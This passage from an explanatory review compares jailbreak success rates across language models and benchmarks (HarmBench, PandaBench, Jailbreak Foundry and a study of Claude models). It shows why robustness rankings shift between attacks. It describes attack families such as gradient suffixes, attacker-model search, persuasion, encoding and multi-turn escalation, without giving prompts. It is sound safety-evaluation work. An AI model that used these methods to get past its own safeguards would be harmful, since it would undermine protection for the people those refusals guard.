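# Attack-specific robustness: why no language model ranks as most robust against every jailbreak method

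## Jailbreak methods, success rates and what "most robust" means

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a weapon or a fraud. Researchers have published many jailbreak methods since 2023, and *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, lists 34. Researchers also use these methods to compare models. They run the same attack on each model, a judge counts how often it succeeds, and the model with the lowest count ranks as the most robust. This gives a clear order for one attack, but the order usually changes from one attack to the next, so it is unclear which model, if any, is the most robust overall.

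### Safety training and refusal

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large collection of documents. After pretraining, it will continue nearly any text, harmful or not. Safety training then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests. For example, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of their small models on example conversations, including three public collections of safety data, and then on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer in each pair. The safety data included some jailbreaks that people had already used in the wild.

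This procedure changes the probabilities of a model's responses to the kinds of request that the examples cover, but it doesn't install a rule. Developers have to hope that the change carries over to other kinds of request, and jailbreaks are cases where it did not.

Jailbreak success rates don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so the most robust model in a table may not be the best one to use. A model that refused everything would top any ranking by refusals, which is why the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answers to harmless ones. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "overkill" for refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

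### The parts of a jailbreak test

A test starts from a list of harmful requests that the target model (the model under attack) would normally refuse. The attack turns each request into a new prompt, the target responds, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether the attack succeeded. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, the judge compares the response with the original request rather than the rewritten prompt, because the rewriting may have hidden what the attacker wanted.

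The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of successes. In the form that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, used for their benchmark,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(r_i, y)$$

where $y$ is the harmful behaviour, $r_i$ is the target's response to the $i$-th of $N$ attack prompts, and $c$ equals 1 if the judge finds a success and 0 otherwise. A lower ASR means a more robust target.

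That formula counts attempts, but many papers count requests, which can give a very different rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the common version, in which a request counts as broken if any of up to $K$ responses to it succeeds. Suppose a tester tries four requests five times each, and the judge finds 0, 0, 1 and 3 successes. The ASR is 4 out of 20 (20%) when counted by attempts and 2 out of 4 (50%) when counted by requests.

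More attempts raise the request-level success rate even when the attack itself doesn't improve. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of $p = 1\%$, for which this chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. The success rate per participant can likewise be much higher than the rate per attempt. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (about 26%) managed at least one. An ASR therefore means little without the attack budget, meaning the queries, turns, retries, samples or computation that the attacker may use on one harmful request.

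Attack success rate (ASR) also depends on what the judge counts as a success. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven open models, Mistral-7B has an overall ASR of 62.0% if partly harmful answers count and 8.8% if only fully harmful ones do. The model with the lowest overall ASR also changes with the standard, from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B.

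The target of an attack is one particular set of weights, and the result may not carry over to a sibling model. For their main experiment, Chang and colleagues took existing models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining and gave them all the same safety training. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on its sibling in only 27% of pairs. When the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of the later training, the figure was 67%. These models have a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

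Model-level robustness is the resistance of the model alone, while system-level robustness includes the whole product, with any filters on its inputs and outputs. Leaderboards sometimes mix the two. For example, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints but tests open-weight models without safety classifiers. The results fairly reflect what a motivated attacker would face, but they don't compare safety training on equal terms.

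### Attack families

Attackers differ in how much of the target model they can see. With white-box access, they can use the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output probabilities. With black-box access, they see only the text output. In a transfer attack, the attacker works around this limit by preparing the attack on one model and then using it on another.

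Jailbreak methods can also be adaptive, changing in response to the target's behaviour or to a defence the attacker knows about, or static, sending the same input whatever the target does. An attack family is a group of methods that work in a similar way, and the table lists the main families.

| Family | Examples | Access | Feedback used | General weakness exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based suffixes | GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) | White-box | Gradients, at every step | Next-word prediction reacts to odd strings that safety training never covered |
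| Iterative attacks driven by an attacker model (a language model that writes or revises the prompts) | PAIR, TAP | Black-box | The target's replies | Refusal depends on how a request is worded and framed |
| Persuasive reframing | PAP | Black-box | None needed | Training to be helpful competes with training to refuse |
| Encoding and disguise | CipherChat, FlipAttack | Black-box | None needed | The model can read formats that its safety data hardly covered |
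| Repeated sampling | Best-of-N | Black-box | Whether a try succeeded | Outputs vary at random, so small chances add up |
| Many-shot | Long prompts full of examples | Black-box | None needed | Models pick up patterns of behaviour from the prompt |
| Multi-turn escalation | Crescendo, ActorBreaker | Black-box | The reply at each turn | Safety data consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges |
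| Human red teaming | Public contests, hired experts | Usually black-box | Anything a person can notice | No fixed one; people switch between all of the above |

Lin and colleagues argue that attack strategies of this kind come from the basic abilities and training of language models, such as completing a text, following instructions and generalizing across languages and tasks. If they are right, developers cannot simply remove the weakness, because users want the abilities that cause it.

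The attacks in the table's rows overlap more than they appear to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts 30 attacks by how they search for a prompt and how they package the request. PAIR, for example, searches using the target's replies and packages the request in a story or role. Two attacks may share one of these features but not the other.

Jailbreak methods also differ in how many tokens they use. On Llama-3-8B, the attacks that Xu and colleagues timed used from about 900 to about 444,000 tokens on average. When models rank differently under two such attacks, the cause may be the difference in mechanism, the difference in token budget, or both.

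### Three claims that get run together

People who say that no model is robust to jailbreaks may mean that every model often fails against at least one attack. They may instead mean that no model is the most robust against every attack, or that the ranking of models under one attack is a poor guide to their ranking under another.

| Target model | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z |
|---|---|---|---|
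| A | 4% | 10% | 70% |
| B | 9% | 30% | 80% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 95% |

Attack Z has a high success rate against all three models, but A still has the lowest ASR in every column. A model dominates the others when its ASR is no higher than theirs under every attack tested. A is therefore clearly the most robust of the three, even though it is far from safe.

If every rate is divided by ten and A's rate under attack Y is then raised to 2.8%, no rate is above 9.5%, so no attack succeeds often against any model. But C now has the lowest rate under attack Y, at 2.5%, so A no longer dominates. A and C have undergone a rank reversal, meaning that A is more robust than C under one attack and less robust under another. Rank reversals do not always remove dominance. In the original table, B and C switch order between X and Y, but A is the most robust under both.

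Whether one order predicts another is a matter of degree, and the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. Rank the models under each attack, ignore the size of the gaps, and see how closely the two sets of ranks agree. A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no consistent relation, and −1 means the exact reverse. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. In the original table the ranks of A, B and C are 1, 2, 3 under attack X and 1, 3, 2 under attack Y. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

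Three models are too few to show the difference between dominance and prediction, since ρ can take only four values. With ten models, if the top two swap ranks between two attacks and the other eight keep theirs, no model dominates, but ρ is 0.99 and one attack predicts the other almost perfectly. If one model is always first and the other nine are in random order under each attack, that model dominates, but ρ averages only about 0.27. Dominance is mostly what matters to a buyer who needs one model, while ρ matters to a researcher who wants a single cheap attack to stand in for a whole benchmark.

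There is good evidence that every model up to early 2025 is highly vulnerable to at least one attack. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, and each model had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 64% under one of them. A model with a low average ASR can still be highly vulnerable to a particular attack. Fang and colleagues tested the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B against 30 attacks and measured a mean ASR of 9.13%. Half of the attacks never succeeded, but one had an ASR of 82%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers found universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across a range of harmful request categories) in every system they tried.

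The claim that every model is vulnerable to some attack is harder to demonstrate for newer systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each of four commercial models for the safety organisation FAR.AI. They called a jailbreak universal if its ASR exceeded 75% in at least one of five areas of weapons and cyber misuse. They found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, they left out all attacks that search iteratively against the live target, which are among the stronger ones. One successful attack can establish the claim for a model, but no finite number of failed attacks can refute it, because it also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

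In the same matrix from Xu and colleagues, no model does at least as well as all the others against every attack. Four models have the lowest attack success rate (ASR), alone or tied, under at least one attack. OpenAI's o1-mini has the lowest average ASR, at 16.8%. But ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, succeeds against o1-mini 68.5% of the time and never succeeds against Qwen2.5-Max.

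In other comparisons, no model is best against every attack, but the differences are small. Four Qwen3.5 models in *aiXamine* (2026) score 98 or more out of 100 for robustness under each of three attacks. A different one leads each time, never by more than one point. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Llama-3-8B has the lowest ASR overall and the second highest under obfuscation, but its 64% under obfuscation is only eight points above the lowest rate for that family, a difference of four prompts out of 50.

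How well a model's robustness to one attack predicts its robustness to another depends heavily on the two attacks. The rates that Xu and colleagues report for ten models give a correlation (ρ) of about 0.83 between FlipAttack and DrAttack, which both take apart the wording of the request. The correlation is about 0.49 between PAIR and ReNeLLM, and about 0.01 between CipherChat, which encodes the request, and GPTFuzzer, which mutates ready-made prompt templates. These three pairs were chosen from 78 to show the spread, and with only ten models, even 0.49 is not distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

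Timm and colleagues report a much higher figure, 0.93, between random and expert-guided combinations of techniques. However, both kinds of combination drew on the same pool of techniques, and the ten items ranked were two models in each of five areas of misuse. The figure is therefore some evidence that closely related attacks exploit the same weak spots, but not that unrelated attacks do.

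## Benchmarks that test many models against many attacks

A benchmark matrix is better evidence of how often the order of models changes than a few pairs of attacks picked to show the spread. It has one row per model and one column per attack, and one team fills in the cells using the same requests and the same judge. Three large ones are HarmBench (2024), PandaBench (2025) and Jailbreak Foundry (2026). HarmBench's models are old, with the newest dating from late 2023. But it gives every attack success rate as a number, while the other two show most of theirs as heatmaps, so it is the best of the three for checking how closely the results of two attacks agree.

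### HarmBench: 18 attacks and 33 models

Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, which made the published attack success rates (ASRs) nearly impossible to compare. Nobody had standardised the number of tokens that the target could generate, and that setting alone changed the ASR by up to 30%. They therefore fixed everything except the attack and the target. They wrote 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image, and ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Of the 400 text-only requests, 200 stand alone, 100 refer to an accompanying background passage, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

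The judge for most requests was a version of Llama 2 13B that the team had fine-tuned for the job. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. It counts a response as a success if the target clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the result is poor. Without this rule, a model too weak to write working malware would look safer than a capable one. The copyright requests have a stricter judge, which checks whether the protected text appears, so a weak model can look safe on them. Koala 7B, an early open chat model, has an ASR of 0% on copyright requests in every column, probably because it can't recite the books. About half of the standalone requests succeed against it with no attack.

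The team's main finding is that no attack or defence is uniformly effective. Every attack has a low ASR on at least one model, and every model does badly against at least one attack. The table in the main text covers 29 models in 16 columns, 15 for attacks and one for the bare requests. The eight commercial models have rates in only eight columns because the other attacks need access to a model's internals.

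### One order under GCG, another under TAP

The robustness ranking of six models with about seven billion parameters changes with the attack. Five are ordinary open-weight chat models. Mazeika and colleagues made the sixth, R2D2, by training a model to refuse the prompts that GCG, a gradient-based suffix attack, was producing. Another attack, TAP, relies on an attacker model.

| Target model | ASR under GCG | Rank | ASR under TAP | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
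|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 5.5% | 1 | 60.8% | 5 | 16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 2 | 9.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0% | 3 | 57.0% | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen 7B | 59.2% | 4 | 53.0% | 3 | 1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5% | 5 | 51.0% | 2 | 9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5% | 6 | 66.5% | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 28, so Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 28}{6 \times 35} = 0.2$$

R2D2, a specially trained model, causes much of the disagreement between the GCG and TAP rankings. It accounts for 16 of the total squared rank difference of 28. Without it, the other five models rank 1 to 5 under GCG and 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 under TAP, so the squared differences sum to 8 and ρ rises to 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

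The remaining reversal is between Orca 2 and Vicuna. Orca 2 leads by 19.5 points under GCG, but Vicuna leads by only six under TAP, or about 24 requests out of 400, and some of that could be luck. Luck can't plausibly explain the reversal between R2D2 and Llama 2, because R2D2 is 27 points better under one attack and more than 51 points worse under the other. The mix of requests doesn't explain the pattern either. The six models keep the same order under each attack when only the standalone requests are counted. When only the requests with background are counted, the order is the same except that Orca 2 and R2D2 tie under TAP.

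Those six models are a small, selected sample. The table includes 19 open models that were tested against both attacks. Across all 19, ρ is about 0.42, and without R2D2 it is about 0.53, so R2D2 explains only part of the disagreement between the attacks. If the three Llama 2 models are also excluded, ρ for the remaining 15 falls to about 0.2, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few models. Much of the agreement between GCG and TAP therefore comes from the Llama 2 models, which are hard to break with either attack. The other 15 are within 24 points of each other under GCG and 20 under TAP, so small differences can easily change their order.

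Similar attacks give more similar results across models. In the table, GCG and AutoPrompt both build a suffix from gradients, and PAIR and TAP are also closely related. Over the same 19 models, ρ is about 0.82 for GCG and AutoPrompt and about 0.78 for PAIR and TAP. For the four pairs that combine one attack from each family, it ranges from 0.41 to 0.64. Xu and colleagues' rates for ten newer models also suggest this pattern, since the highest correlation quoted from them is between two attacks that work alike.

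A model's average also depends on the mix of attacks. Seven of the 16 columns are suffix attacks similar to GCG, and R2D2 averages 2.7% on those and about 31% on the other nine. Its overall mean of about 19% is the fourth lowest among the 21 open models, about 15 points below the fifth lowest. Without the suffix attacks, R2D2 would still rank fourth, but its mean would be less than three points below the fifth lowest.

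### Does every model do badly against something?

The claim holds for the 21 open models, each of which has an ASR of at least 30% under some attack. Llama 2 13B has the lowest worst-case ASR, 30% under GCG.

Claude 2's attack success rate is at most 4.8% in all eight columns where it has one, and the rate for its successor, Claude 2.1, never exceeds 4.1%. The claim by Mazeika and colleagues, which they illustrate with a chart of open models, doesn't extend to these two.

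That does not prove Claude 2 was robust. It never faced white-box attacks, which were the most successful ones against Llama 2. Anthropic's API also had filters that the testers could not switch off, so Claude 2's row describes the whole system, not the model alone. The row also depends on which attacks HarmBench included. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a separate test of CodeAttack, which HarmBench did not include. CodeAttack succeeded against Claude 2 between 24% and 74% of the time, depending on one setting. Claude 2 therefore probably had a serious weakness that HarmBench's results do not show.

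Claude 2 comes close to dominating the other models in the eight columns it appears in, with three exceptions. Llama 2 7B has a lower rate on bare requests and on prompts that an attacker model wrote without feedback, and R2D2 has a lower rate on transferred suffixes. Each of these gaps is under three percentage points. The gap on bare requests comes entirely from copyright, where Claude 2 reproduced protected text 5% of the time and Llama 2 7B never did. The two models have identical rates on the other two kinds of request.

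HarmBench's solid evidence that no model is most robust against every attack comes mainly from open models, whose weights the testers had. R2D2 is far more robust than all the other open models under GCG, but far less robust than Llama 2 under TAP. The benchmark gives weaker support to the claim that every model is highly vulnerable to at least one attack.

### What stays the same from attack to attack

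Much of the ranking in the same table is consistent across attacks. Excluding R2D2, all three Llama 2 models have a lower ASR than each of the 17 other open models in every column where both have a rate. A buyer choosing among these 20 models would therefore have picked a Llama 2 model whichever of these attacks they used. Only the order within the Llama 2 family would have changed, and the ASRs there usually differ by a few points.

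Zephyr 7B is at the other end, with an ASR of at least 58.8% in every column except persuasive reframing, where it is 32.9%. Its developers tuned it to be helpful and did not train it to avoid harmful output. About 65% of the bare requests succeed, and GCG adds only about four points. The choice of attack makes little difference when a model rarely refuses the bare requests.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models in the same family have similar attack success rates regardless of size, at least between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Under TAP, for example, the Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters have rates of 53.0%, 48.8% and 50.2%. The researchers conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size. Results for three models with 7 billion parameters support this. Under TAP, Vicuna has a rate of 51.0% and Orca 2 has 57.0%, but Meta's Llama 2 chat model has 9.3%.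 All three are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so the large difference must come mostly from what each developer did after pretraining.

Even versions of the same model can be vulnerable to different attacks. HarmBench includes two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June and November 2023. Jailbreak templates that people had posted online succeed 24.5% of the time against the June version and 2.8% against the November one, but plain requests with no jailbreak succeed more often against the November version (33.0%) than the June one (21.3%). Against GPT-4 Turbo, also from November, the posted templates succeed only 2.6% of the time, while prompts that TAP had prepared against GPT-4 succeed 58.5% of the time. OpenAI may have trained the November versions on the templates then in circulation, but HarmBench's results aren't enough to confirm that.

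ASR also depends on the kind of harm requested. Requests for misinformation had the highest ASR on the Llama 2 and GPT models, while requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs had the highest on Baichuan 2 and Starling. A ranking of models can therefore change with the list of requests, even if the attack stays the same.

### PandaBench: 49 models and one attacker model

In comparisons like HarmBench, an attack may do well because of the model that writes its prompts. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in PandaBench by using the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for every attack that needed a model to write its prompts. They ran 19 attacks on 49 models, using 100 requests from an existing set, JailbreakBench. Their judge scores each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success.

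These choices probably help keep the rates low. The strongest attack, a random search, averages 24% across the models, and the next two average 15% and 13%. The models still differ widely. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 average below 3% with no added defence, while DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B average above 20%. Commercial models generally do better than open ones.

Newer models are not reliably safer. Some Qwen3 models do worse than the older Qwen2.5, and safety varies more among recent releases than among earlier ones. As in HarmBench, the developer's choices seem to matter more than the release date. Shen and colleagues found that larger models of the same generation tend to be safer, which differs from HarmBench's result. One possible reason is that PandaBench includes models as small as 0.6 billion parameters, while HarmBench starts at about seven billion, so only PandaBench could show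 an effect of size among very small models.

PandaBench provides less evidence about rank reversals, because its published results for models are mostly averages over attacks. If a model's mean attack success rate over 19 equally weighted attacks is 3%, one attack could still succeed 57% of the time and the rest never. Shen and colleagues report that certain attacks have unexpectedly high success rates against some of the commercial models, which suggests that this kind of unevenness occurs in practice.

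They also scored the same responses with other judges. A simple judge that looks for refusal phrases agreed with the language-model judges barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The language-model judges agreed with each other only moderately. HarmBench and Jailbreak Foundry each use a single judge for their main comparison (apart from HarmBench's copyright check), so their tables alone can't show how much the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

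### Jailbreak Foundry: newer attacks and very uneven profiles

For Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code. They ran all 30 on ten models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.1, with GPT-4o as the only judge. The set has no white-box attacks.

GPT-5.1 has a mean ASR of 29.5%, but few of its results are close to that figure. Six attacks, including TAP, never succeed against it, while two variants of JAIL-CON succeed 94% and 90% of the time and AIR, a multi-turn attack, succeeds 78% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest mean of the ten models, at 9.13%, but its results also vary widely. Only five attacks reach 20% against it, but Mousetrap reaches 82% and another reaches 51.1%. In slides presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Fang and colleagues conclude that a model has no single robustness score independent of the attack.

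Fang and colleagues also found that the best way of searching for a prompt depends on the target. Attacks that use the target's replies do best over all ten models, with a mean of 60.3%. Against GPT-4 they average 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many independent variants. Against GPT-5.1, attacks that use replies average 26.8%, while those that try independent variants average 50.9%. The researchers suggest that feedback helps only when a target's refusals give the attacker useful information.

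That explanation may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The sampling group has only five attacks, and two of them are variants of JAIL-CON, at 94% and 90%. Since the group averages 50.9%, the other three must average about 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that use feedback. The reversal on GPT-5.1 therefore depends on two versions of one method, which may work for reasons unrelated to how it searches.

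The evidence is firmer for attacks that write the request as code, a database query or another formal structure. Their success rates average 65.2% against GPT-5.1 and only 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B. There are just three such attacks, but all three must succeed more often against GPT-5.1. AIR succeeds 78% of the time against that model, so the other two must each succeed at least 17% of the time, while none of the three can exceed about 6% against GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI optimised its commercial assistant to handle structured requests reliably and could tune the open model more conservatively, but they did not test this.

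The same sums show that which of these two models is more robust depends on the attack. The stronger JAIL-CON variant succeeds 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 and never against GPT-OSS-120B. Mousetrap, which is also in the sampling group, succeeds 82% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B. Its rate against GPT-5.1 can't be above about 71%, because the group's average leaves only that much for the three attacks other than JAIL-CON combined. GPT-OSS-120B is therefore safer than GPT-5.1 by 94 points under JAIL-CON but less safe by at least 11 points under Mousetrap.

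Success rates vary within a family of attacks. Eleven of the 30 attacks disguise the request so that the target has to reconstruct it, and their average success rate against GPT-5.1 is 26.0%. Without the two JAIL-CON variants, the average drops to about 11%. A tester who had sampled only a few of the other nine would have judged GPT-5.1 fairly safe against disguised requests.

Some models, however, are weak against every attack, as in HarmBench. GPT-3.5 Turbo has an ASR of at least 50% under all 30 attacks, with a mean of 78.8%. GPT-OSS-120B has a lower rate than GPT-3.5 Turbo under at least 26 of them, so testing with almost any one of these attacks would rank the two correctly. Thirteen of the 30 attacks succeed at least 70% of the time against six or more of the ten models. Xu and colleagues likewise found that ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack with an average ASR of 61.35%, was one of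 the two attacks whose success was least concentrated on particular models. Attacks that work on most models are a general safety problem, but they provide little evidence about which model is safer.

### GPT-4o below 3% and at 74.5%

GPT-4o is among the safest models in PandaBench, with an average ASR below 3%. In Jailbreak Foundry, its average ASR is 74.5%, and Fang and colleagues name it as one of three models vulnerable to nearly every attack.

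Some of the gap between 74.5% and 9.13% may come from how attacks got into Jailbreak Foundry and which models researchers used to develop them. Fang and colleagues checked each reproduction against a model from the original paper, usually the latest GPT model in its main results. That model was GPT-4o for 19 of the 30 attacks and GPT-4 for another nine, so the benchmark consists largely of attacks that had already worked on GPT-4o. The papers behind 18 of the attacks appeared before OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, so the researchers could not have developed those attacks on it.

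The choice of attacks can't be the only reason, because one simple rewording attack appears in both benchmarks. When Fang and colleagues tested their version on requests from JailbreakBench, which PandaBench also uses, it succeeded 83.9% of the time against GPT-4o. In PandaBench, the average success rate over 19 attacks is below 3%, so no single attack can be above 57%. The two set-ups differ in several ways that could matter. Fang and colleagues' version makes up to 20 attempts per request, while PandaBench uses a small model to write the prompts and counts only the top score as a success. The published figures don't separate the effects of these differences. Both benchmarks also include an attack called AIM, but PandaBench's is a role-play template and Jailbreak Foundry's is an unrelated encoding method.

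Budgets differ within Jailbreak Foundry too, because each attack runs at the settings of its own paper. PAIR, for example, uses far more tokens per request than ReNeLLM. This makes it unfair to compare the strength of attacks by ASR alone, and it also affects averages over attacks. It has less effect on the ranking of models under a single attack, since they all face the same settings. HarmBench has a related problem because, to save money, it replaced the commercial models that some attacks rely on with the open model Mixtral. TAP prompts prepared with GPT-4 as the judge then succeeded more often against GPT-4 Turbo (58.5%) than TAP aimed directly at GPT-4 Turbo with Mixtral as the judge (36.4%).

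The requests are also old. Jailbreak Foundry uses AdvBench, a list from 2023 in which Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct behaviours after removing near-duplicates. One of these researchers spent ten minutes on Google with 20 AdvBench requests and found that search results answered half of them. A model that refuses such requests under attack may not refuse more specialised ones. In HarmBench, none of the requests that came with background information could be answered by a search, and their average ASR was considerably higher than that of the standalone requests.

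## A matched comparison of three models from one developer

Benchmarks such as HarmBench compare models from many developers, who use different training methods and filters. A comparison within one company removes some of these differences. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), written for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tests the same harmful requests on three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1. Two of the attacks covered all three models in full, and Fable 5 was the most robust under both. The choice of attack mainly changes the size of the differences in robustness between the models.

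### One leader and unequal gaps

Franco used 7,826 requests and had black-box access to each model through the same gateway. The attacker was an uncensored open-weight model, so its refusals couldn't affect the results. TAP and PAIR are the two attacks that use the target's replies. TAP explores several branches of candidate prompts and drops the weak ones, while PAIR revises its prompts in a simpler loop. PAP, the persuasion attack, makes a single attempt. Static disguise applies six fixed transformations, such as an encoding.

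During each attack, an automatic scorer flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies then assessed the flagged responses, and Franco counted a response as a success only if at least four judges rated it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
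| Static disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fable 5 has the lowest ASR in every row, so it is the most robust of the three models against these attacks. With TAP and PAP combined, it also has the lowest ASR in nine of the ten harm categories, and in the tenth, child safety, its ASR is only 0.13 points higher than Fable 5.1's. Franco's argument that there is no single most robust model is based on the three having different weak topics, not on how they rank against each attack.

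Comparing three models under TAP and PAP is a weak test of whether the order of models depends on the attack, because two random orders of three models match one time in six. The two attacks are also fairly similar, since in both an attacker model rewords the request in ordinary language.

The gaps between the models vary across attacks much more than their order does. TAP succeeded 667 times against Opus 4.8 and 685 times against Fable 5.1, a difference well within chance. PAP, which uses a single persuasive rewrite, succeeded 235 times against Opus 4.8 and 597 times against Fable 5.1, or two and a half times as often. A tester who used only TAP would have missed this difference and judged the two models about equally safe.

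The benefit of searching also depends on the target model. TAP succeeds about 12 times as often as PAP against Fable 5 and 2.8 times as often against Opus 4.8, but only 1.15 times as often against Fable 5.1. TAP's success rate against Fable 5.1 is about one percentage point higher than PAP's, although Franco in one passage calls PAP the most effective attack on that model.

The rates for static disguise are per attempt, and each request had six attempts, so the rate per request could be higher. Even if every success came from a different request, the rate per request would be only 1.0% for Opus 4.8 (80 of 7,826) and 0.2% for Fable 5 (17 of 7,826). This result covers six well-known disguises and two models, which is too narrow to support Franco's conclusion that obfuscation alone no longer works against frontier models. In Jailbreak Foundry, two attacks that disguise the request succeeded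 at least 90% of the time against GPT-5.1.

### Stricter judges and missing data

Franco kept every judge's verdict, so the combined TAP and PAP results can be recounted with a different number of votes. Fable 5 has the lowest ASR regardless of the number used.

| Target model | One vote | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
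| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 switch ranks when one or two judges' votes are enough to count a jailbreak as successful. The differences at these thresholds are under half a point and could be due to chance, so the two models are better described as tied there. Opus 4.8's results improve more as the threshold rises because the judges disagreed more often about its responses.

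Franco's first version, from June 2026, covered only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and it counted an attempt as a success if two of three judges agreed. The success rates were 11.51% for Opus 4.8 and 6.10% for Fable 5 under TAP, and 3.67% and 0.54% under PAP. One judge voted yes on nearly every attempt, so in practice a success needed only one more vote. The stricter panel lowered all four rates but didn't change the order.

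The PAIR results are much less reliable. They cover 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm for Opus 4.8 and only 27 for Fable 5, because a software fault stopped the Fable 5 run. Franco abandoned the Fable 5.1 run because of its cost. Fable 5's success rate of 4.70% could rise or fall if the missing subcategories were included, so only the count of 177 successes is a lower bound, although Franco describes the rate as one. In the three broad categories with nearly complete results for both models, PAIR succeeds about 10% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. This supports Fable 5's lead, but the whole difference comes from cybersecurity, where the rates are 18.5% and 0.3%. In the other two categories combined, the rates are about 5.8% and 6.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

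### Counting only the answered prompts

The models also differ in how often they return any text at all. Over TAP and PAP together, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. An empty response can't be harmful, so the ASR is the product of two rates:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = P(\text{answered}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{answered})$$

A prompt counts as answered if any text came back, even a written refusal. The conditioned rate is the success rate among answered prompts, calculated by dividing the ASR by the share of prompts answered.

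The conditioned rate is the ASR divided by the share of prompts the model answered under the same attack. The published shares combine both attacks, but dividing an attack's ASR by its conditioned rate gives the share for that attack. For Fable 5 under TAP, the ASR is 5.02% and the conditioned rate is 9.74%, so the model answered about 52% of the prompts. Of those roughly 4,030 answers, 393 were harmful.

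| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP: share answered (derived) | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| TAP: success rate among answered | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP: share answered (derived) | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| PAP: success rate among answered | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under TAP, nearly all of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 disappears when only answered prompts are counted. Opus 4.8's ASR is 1.70 times Fable 5's, mostly because it answered 1.63 times as often. Its answers were harmful only 1.04 times as often. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 have almost the same ASR, but Fable 5.1 answered fewer prompts. The share of its answers that were harmful is therefore about two points higher, a larger gap than chance would normally produce.

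Conditioning has much less effect under PAP. Fable 5.1's ASR is 18 times Fable 5's, and its conditioned rate is 14 times as high. Franco therefore concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasive framing and much less in their resistance to search.

### Whether conditioning is fair

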